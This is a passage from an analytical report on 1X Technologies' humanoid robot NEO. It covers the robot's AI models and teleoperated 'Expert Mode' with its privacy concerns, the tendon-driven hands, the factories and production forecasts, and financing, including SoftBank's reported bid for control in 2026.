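where L_location is the error in locating hands and objects, L_movement is the error in copying the recorded movement, and s is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. A failed grasp therefore taught Redwood more about where the bottle was, but not directly which movement to avoid. This was still some way from the trial-and-error learning that Børnich wanted.

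1X showed NEO fetching objects, opening doors and bracing a hand against a wall while pulling a heavy door. In one continuous take, it grasped bottles that were not in its training data from various locations. It could use its left hand, right hand or both without a separate rule for choosing. 1X also listed stair climbing with stereo vision, which EVE could not do because it had wheels. The videos show that NEO could do these things, but the company gave no success rates.

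1X advertised that onboard control let NEO work in basements and at wilderness campsites. Spoken commands still went through a language model running elsewhere, so a robot without a connection could presumably continue a task but not take a new one by voice. Segal quotes Børnich that same month as saying that current AIs "completely fail at most reasoning tasks".

### From Moss to Palo Alto

1X had been shifting towards California since Jang joined in 2022, because of its work on AI. For a time, by its own account, the company developed AI around San Francisco Bay and had a new factory in Norway. By July 2024 it had an office in Sunnyvale, in Silicon Valley, and was hiring people to sell a consumer product.

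The Robot Report's *1X adds talent from BMW, Tesla to strengthen leadership team* (2024) covers three appointments. Jorge Milburn, the new head of sales, had spent nearly ten years at Tesla and helped launch the Model 3 in Europe. Dar Sleeper, also from Tesla, had worked on the Cybertruck campaign and was to build demand in the Bay Area. Per Selvaag, the new head of design, had been a lead designer at BMW, then worked elsewhere and run his own consultancy. None of the three was a robotics engineer, which suggests that 1X thought it lacked expertise in sales, marketing and design. In August 2025, 1X hired Vikram Kothari, who had run supply chains at SpaceX, as head of operations.

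In January 2025, 1X bought Kind Humanoid, a small robotics company in Palo Alto. Kind was best known for enlisting the designer Yves Béhar to work on its first commercial robot. Its founder, Christoph Kohstall, a former Google robotics researcher, joined 1X with the design team.

In July 2025, 1X announced it would bring its Moss and Sunnyvale teams together at a new headquarters in Palo Alto to speed up development. When the Moonshots presenters visited that August, Børnich said the company had moved in about a month and a half earlier. The presenters saw dozens of Gammas at different stages of development.

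By August 2024, 1X had designed NEO for mass production in Moss, but by June 2025 it was building an American factory. Børnich acknowledged to TBPN that copper, aluminium and steel cost significantly more in the United States than in China, and that American suppliers are not clustered together as Chinese ones are. He thought manufacturing knowledge would take longer to build up than supply chains. This was a practical problem for 1X, because the people who had been making its robots were in Norway. In September 2025, Segal still described the Moss factory as the place where 1X made actuators and assembled and tested both EVE and NEO.

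## Selling and financing NEO, October 2025 to December 2026

1X began taking preorders for NEO on 28 October 2025. Customers could reserve the robot with a $200 deposit and either buy it for $20,000 or subscribe for $499 a month. 1X planned to bring the first robots into American homes in 2026, at least a year before the earliest date Børnich had given in August 2024. The company claimed more than 10,000 orders in the first week, according to *豪掷400亿元！孙正义惨亏割肉后，又“接盘”机器人了* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

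If every one of those customers bought a robot, 1X would take in $200 million. The deposits came to about $2 million. Someone who pays a 1% deposit has not yet decided to spend $20,000, so the deposits are better evidence of interest than of future sales.

Subscriptions also require 1X to pay for the robots before customers do. A subscriber takes 40 months to pay what a buyer pays at once. Suppose half of the 10,000 customers subscribe and each robot costs $20,000 to build, the maximum 1X was aiming for with EVE in 2022. The company would then spend $100 million on those 5,000 robots and collect about $2.5 million a month.

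### Remote operators and privacy

Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO around the time of the launch, and Fortune (2025) reported that the robot did none of its tasks autonomously. 1X had introduced Redwood, its model for controlling the robot, more than four months earlier. The company had good reason to show a major newspaper any autonomy it trusted, so Redwood was probably not yet reliable enough for an unscripted visit.

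1X disclosed this to customers. On its product page, the company promises only basic autonomy at first, according to *孙正义携60亿美元杀回人形机器人赛道*, a report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. For a job that NEO has not learned, the customer books a session in "Expert Mode", and a 1X employee supervises the robot or controls it through a headset. The session also produces training data, much as teleoperated security patrols could with EVE.

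The cost of these sessions could be a serious problem. If 10,000 households each book an hour a day, 1X needs 1,250 operators working full eight-hour shifts with no idle time. At an assumed labor cost of $25 an hour, one household's daily hour costs 1X $750 a month, which is more than the subscription price. An operator who only supervises could watch several robots at once, but one who is using NEO's hands to fold a shirt can't do much else. The business therefore depends on customers needing less help as the robot learns.

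Privacy was the more common objection. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, raised it again in July, when 1X still expected operators to control the first robots. The operator sees the home through NEO's cameras and can move the robot around in it. The person who books a session has agreed to that, but a visiting friend or a child has not.

Børnich replied, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," according to the technology site Boxmining. This follows from his argument that robots learn most from the variety of real homes. That argument explains why 1X needs recordings from homes, but not why customers who pay $20,000 must provide them. 1X could pay volunteers for recordings instead, though it would also have to pay for the robots.

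1X limits what operators can see and do. Mentat, an anonymous web page and thus a weak source, lists background checks on operators, no-go zones and blurring of rooms. A no-go zone can keep NEO out of a bedroom, but NEO's cameras may still see in from the hall through an open door unless the blurring covers it. Background checks can screen out people with a record of misconduct, but not someone who first misuses access on this job. Blurring also makes some chores impractical, because an operator cannot tidy a desk without seeing what is on it.

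### The world model of January 2026

NEO would need fewer operators if it were more autonomous. On 12 January 2026, 1X announced a new version of its world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will see next. While Redwood turns an image and an instruction directly into a movement, the new system first generates a video of NEO doing the job, then works out which movements would produce that video.

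Let o₀ be the current camera image and c the instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf". The video model generates a sequence of future images:

(o₀, c) → ô₁, ô₂, …, ô_T

A second network, g, takes two neighboring images and infers the movement that leads from one to the other:

aₜ = g(ôₜ, ôₜ₊₁)

Engineers call the second step inverse dynamics because it works backward from the result to the action. The robot then carries out the inferred movements.

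The advantage of this design is that the video model can learn from internet videos, which imitation learning cannot use directly because they contain no recorded commands. The model can learn from ordinary footage how cups, drawers and hands behave, and only g needs recordings that pair images with a robot's movements. In its press release, 1X (2026) said it used internet-scale video with further training on robot data, and that NEO could perform tasks with objects and in places it had never encountered.

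A convincing video can still be a bad plan. If the predicted cup passes through the edge of the shelf, g will search for movements to produce something that cannot happen. Force is even harder to judge from video, because a hand holding a paper cup looks almost the same as a hand about to crush it, and fingers tend to hide the point where they touch an object.

1X said the model let NEO "turn any request into an AI capability on demand". That is true in the narrow sense that a video model will produce a video for almost any instruction, but a video doesn't guarantee that NEO will finish the job, which is what a household mainly cares about. The headline also described NEO as "starting to learn on its own", while the text more cautiously described the model as a first major step towards a future in which robots teach themselves.

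### Hands with 25 degrees of freedom

On 9 July 2026, 1X announced new hands that address the problem of force more directly. Each has 25 degrees of freedom, 22 in the fingers and palm and three at the wrist. The motors sit in the forearm and pull tendons that run through the wrist, as many of the muscles that move human fingers do.

The design extends the idea behind Børnich's first motors to the fingers. 1X's *NEO’s Hands* (2026) gives gear ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1, compared with the 100:1 or 200:1 that 1X says is common in robot hands. As in the arms, the low gearing lets a push on a fingertip reach the motor, where the controller can measure it. It also lets the finger yield if a drawer closes on it.

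The fingertips also have a skin that measures pressure, the place of contact and shear, which is force along the surface. Shear matters most when something begins to slip. Suppose two fingers hold a glass from opposite sides, each pressing with force F. If the coefficient of friction is μ and the glass weighs W, the fingers can hold it only while

2μF ≥ W

A 300-gram glass weighs about 2.9 newtons. With a dry grip and a friction coefficient of 0.4, each finger has to press with 3.7 newtons. If soap lowers the coefficient to 0.1, that rises to 14.7 newtons. The fingers can press with up to 45 newtons, according to 1X, but a robot that always squeezed that hard would break wine glasses. A sensor that measures both pressure and shear lets the controller start gently and tighten the grip as the glass begins to move. The controller can also switch to a different grip. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026)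 describes NEO supporting a grape from below instead of pinching it harder.

1X showed the hands installing a light bulb, taking coins from a wallet, zipping a jacket and plugging in a USB-C charger. Citing an interview in WIRED, 钟 reports that engineers had pre-programmed some of the movements or controlled them live, but does not identify which ones. A clumsy hand could not install a bulb however it was controlled, so the videos are good evidence of what the hardware can do, but not that NEO can decide how to do it. 钟 judged that 1X was clearly behind its rival Figure, whose AI model had controlled a robot washing dishes earlier in the year. The Next Web's *Home robots already walk* (2026) likewise praised the hardware and treated the chores and the autonomy as unsolved.

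1X wrote that NEO's new hands would "make data the only barrier to capabilities". The hands may make data a bigger barrier at first, because recordings made with the earlier hands contain no commands for the new joints and no readings from the new skin. 1X probably has to collect much of its grasping data again.

It is also unclear how durable NEO will be. 1X reports testing the wrist well beyond two million cycles under heavy load. A robot that bends its wrist 2,000 times a day would reach two million cycles in under three years, before a subscriber's payments added up to the purchase price. 1X also sealed the hands against water, so NEO can wash them.

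### EQT, the factories and the forecasts

1X also sought business customers. In December 2025, 1X and EQT, whose venture arm had led the Series B round, agreed to make up to 10,000 robots available to companies in EQT's portfolio. That figure is a maximum with no stated minimum, and each company still has to decide whether a humanoid is worth the price.

The EQT agreement is therefore weaker evidence of demand than the 2022 ADT agreement, which at least specified the number of robots. EQT, as a shareholder, also gains if 1X appears to have a large market. The agreement fits poorly with Børnich's case for putting robots in homes, since the customers would be businesses. It makes more sense as a hedge, because a warehouse can pay for a robot that does one dull job well, while a household wants one that does many.

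1X's American factory sites are in Hayward and San Carlos, near its Palo Alto headquarters. The company makes most of the robot itself, including the tendon material, motors, skin and touch sensors for the hands. TBPN Digest reported in 2025 that 1X was also developing its own process for die-casting aluminum, in which a machine forces molten metal into a steel mold. The molds are expensive but each part is cheap to make, so the method pays off only if 1X makes a great many robots.

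In 2025, 1X forecast thousands of robots that year, tens of thousands in 2026 and millions in 2028. By June 2025 it had built only about 100 NEOs of all versions, and it sold none to households that year.

The best public clue to NEO production in 2026 is the number of hands 1X can make. By July, it had made hundreds and claimed capacity for 10,000 by the end of the year, enough for 5,000 robots, or half of the first week's orders. The forecast for 2026 was "tens of thousands" of robots, and even 20,000 would need four times as many hands. Since 1X says every NEO will ship with the new hands, the shortage of hands alone would have kept it from meeting that forecast.

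Deliveries were further behind. In late August 2026, 凤凰网 reported that no customer had received a robot. 1X still planned to ship that year. Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"* had reported in July that the first household robots would have the new hands. On 3 November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called NEO "upcoming" and noted Børnich's promise of robots in homes by the end of the year. As of early December, there appears to be no public report of a customer delivery.

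Employees had meanwhile found a use for NEO heads rejected as factory defects. Koetsier describes a company video in which one sits on some books and starts *The Lord of the Rings* on a television when someone asks for a movie. Other employees had connected such heads to the rest of their homes. The demonstration is charming but not much of an argument for a $20,000 robot, because a smart speaker can do similar work.

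1X could keep its promise to put robots in homes by delivering a few before New Year, but it cannot reach the forecast of tens of thousands.

### The search for money

1X needed a lot of capital to build thousands of robots before customers paid for them. According to 凤凰网, it tried to raise $1 billion at a $10 billion valuation in the autumn of 2025 but raised less than $500 million. The same article puts its valuation in January 2025 at $820 million, so 1X was seeking a roughly twelvefold increase in less than a year.

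Even $300 million would have been three times the entire Series B, but 1X had planned for much more. At $20,000 a robot, building the first week's orders alone would cost $200 million, not including training the AI models and paying the operators.

OpenAI, an investor since the 2023 round, also discussed buying 1X in 2025, but the talks failed. Zhou (2026), in *孙正义，盯上了人形机器人公司1X*, relays a report that OpenAI was considering its own humanoid, but that work on another hardware product had affected the project. Buying 1X would have given OpenAI a robot, a factory and 10,000 people waiting for deliveries.

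On 27 August 2026, The Information's *SoftBank in Talks to Buy Majority Stake in Humanoid Maker 1X* reported that the Japanese investment group SoftBank was negotiating for control of 1X at a valuation of about $6 billion. *Softbank kan bli hovedeier i robotselskapet 1X* (Mehammer, 2026) put this at around 56 billion Norwegian kroner. The $6 billion valuation was 40% below the one 1X had sought the year before and below the price at which it had last sold shares, but more than seven times its January 2025 valuation.

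The amount of money 1X would receive depends on whether SoftBank buys new or existing shares. Buying a majority from current shareholders at the $6 billion valuation would cost SoftBank more than $3 billion, none of which would go to 1X. If SoftBank bought only new shares, all the money would go to 1X, but SoftBank would need more new shares than there are existing ones to get a majority. This would cost more than $3 billion if the $6 billion valuation includes SoftBank's investment, and more than $6 billion if it does not. SoftBank is more likely to buy some of each. 凤凰网 and Zhou both presented the deal as relief for 1X's finances, but only the money spent on new shares would provide that relief.

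SoftBank's record with robots is mixed. It bought the French company Aldebaran in 2012 and launched the humanoid Pepper two years later, then stopped production in 2020 after making about 27,000 units. It bought Boston Dynamics in 2017 and sold 80% of it to Hyundai in 2021, at a valuation of about $1.1 billion. In July 2026, Hyundai announced that it would buy SoftBank's remaining shares in the company.

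SoftBank had nevertheless returned to robotics on a larger scale. In October 2025 it agreed to pay $5.4 billion for the robotics division of the Swiss-Swedish company ABB, and in January 2026 it led a $1.4 billion investment in Skild AI, which develops one AI model for many kinds of robot. 1X would add a home robot and a second set of AI models, and SoftBank might eventually question paying for both sets. 华尔街见闻 found no evidence of a shared technical system among SoftBank's companies.

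The report of 27 August is the last reliable news of the talks. Neither company had announced a deal by then, and Zhou noted that the terms could still change. By early December, no report had appeared that they had signed an agreement or abandoned the talks.

### Børnich's position

Børnich still runs 1X. The company called him "CEO and Founder" in its July announcement of the hands, and Sahlén (2026) described him the same way on 30 November in *Robotmiljonären köper lyxstuga för 89 miljoner*. Neither called him chief technology officer, though he may still direct much of the engineering without that title, as he did with the motors in 2022. Eric Jang, who had led the AI work since 2022, left in 2026.

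Børnich could remain chief executive after a sale to SoftBank but lose control of the company. Whoever holds a majority of the votes can usually choose the board, which can replace the chief executive. Børnich could negotiate protections, such as a fixed term, a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. Norwegian law also requires two-thirds of the votes to change a company's articles, so if the deal covers shares in a Norwegian parent, other owners with more than a third could block a change. Without such protections, SoftBank could decide to send NEO to factories first, and Børnich would have to persuade it otherwise.
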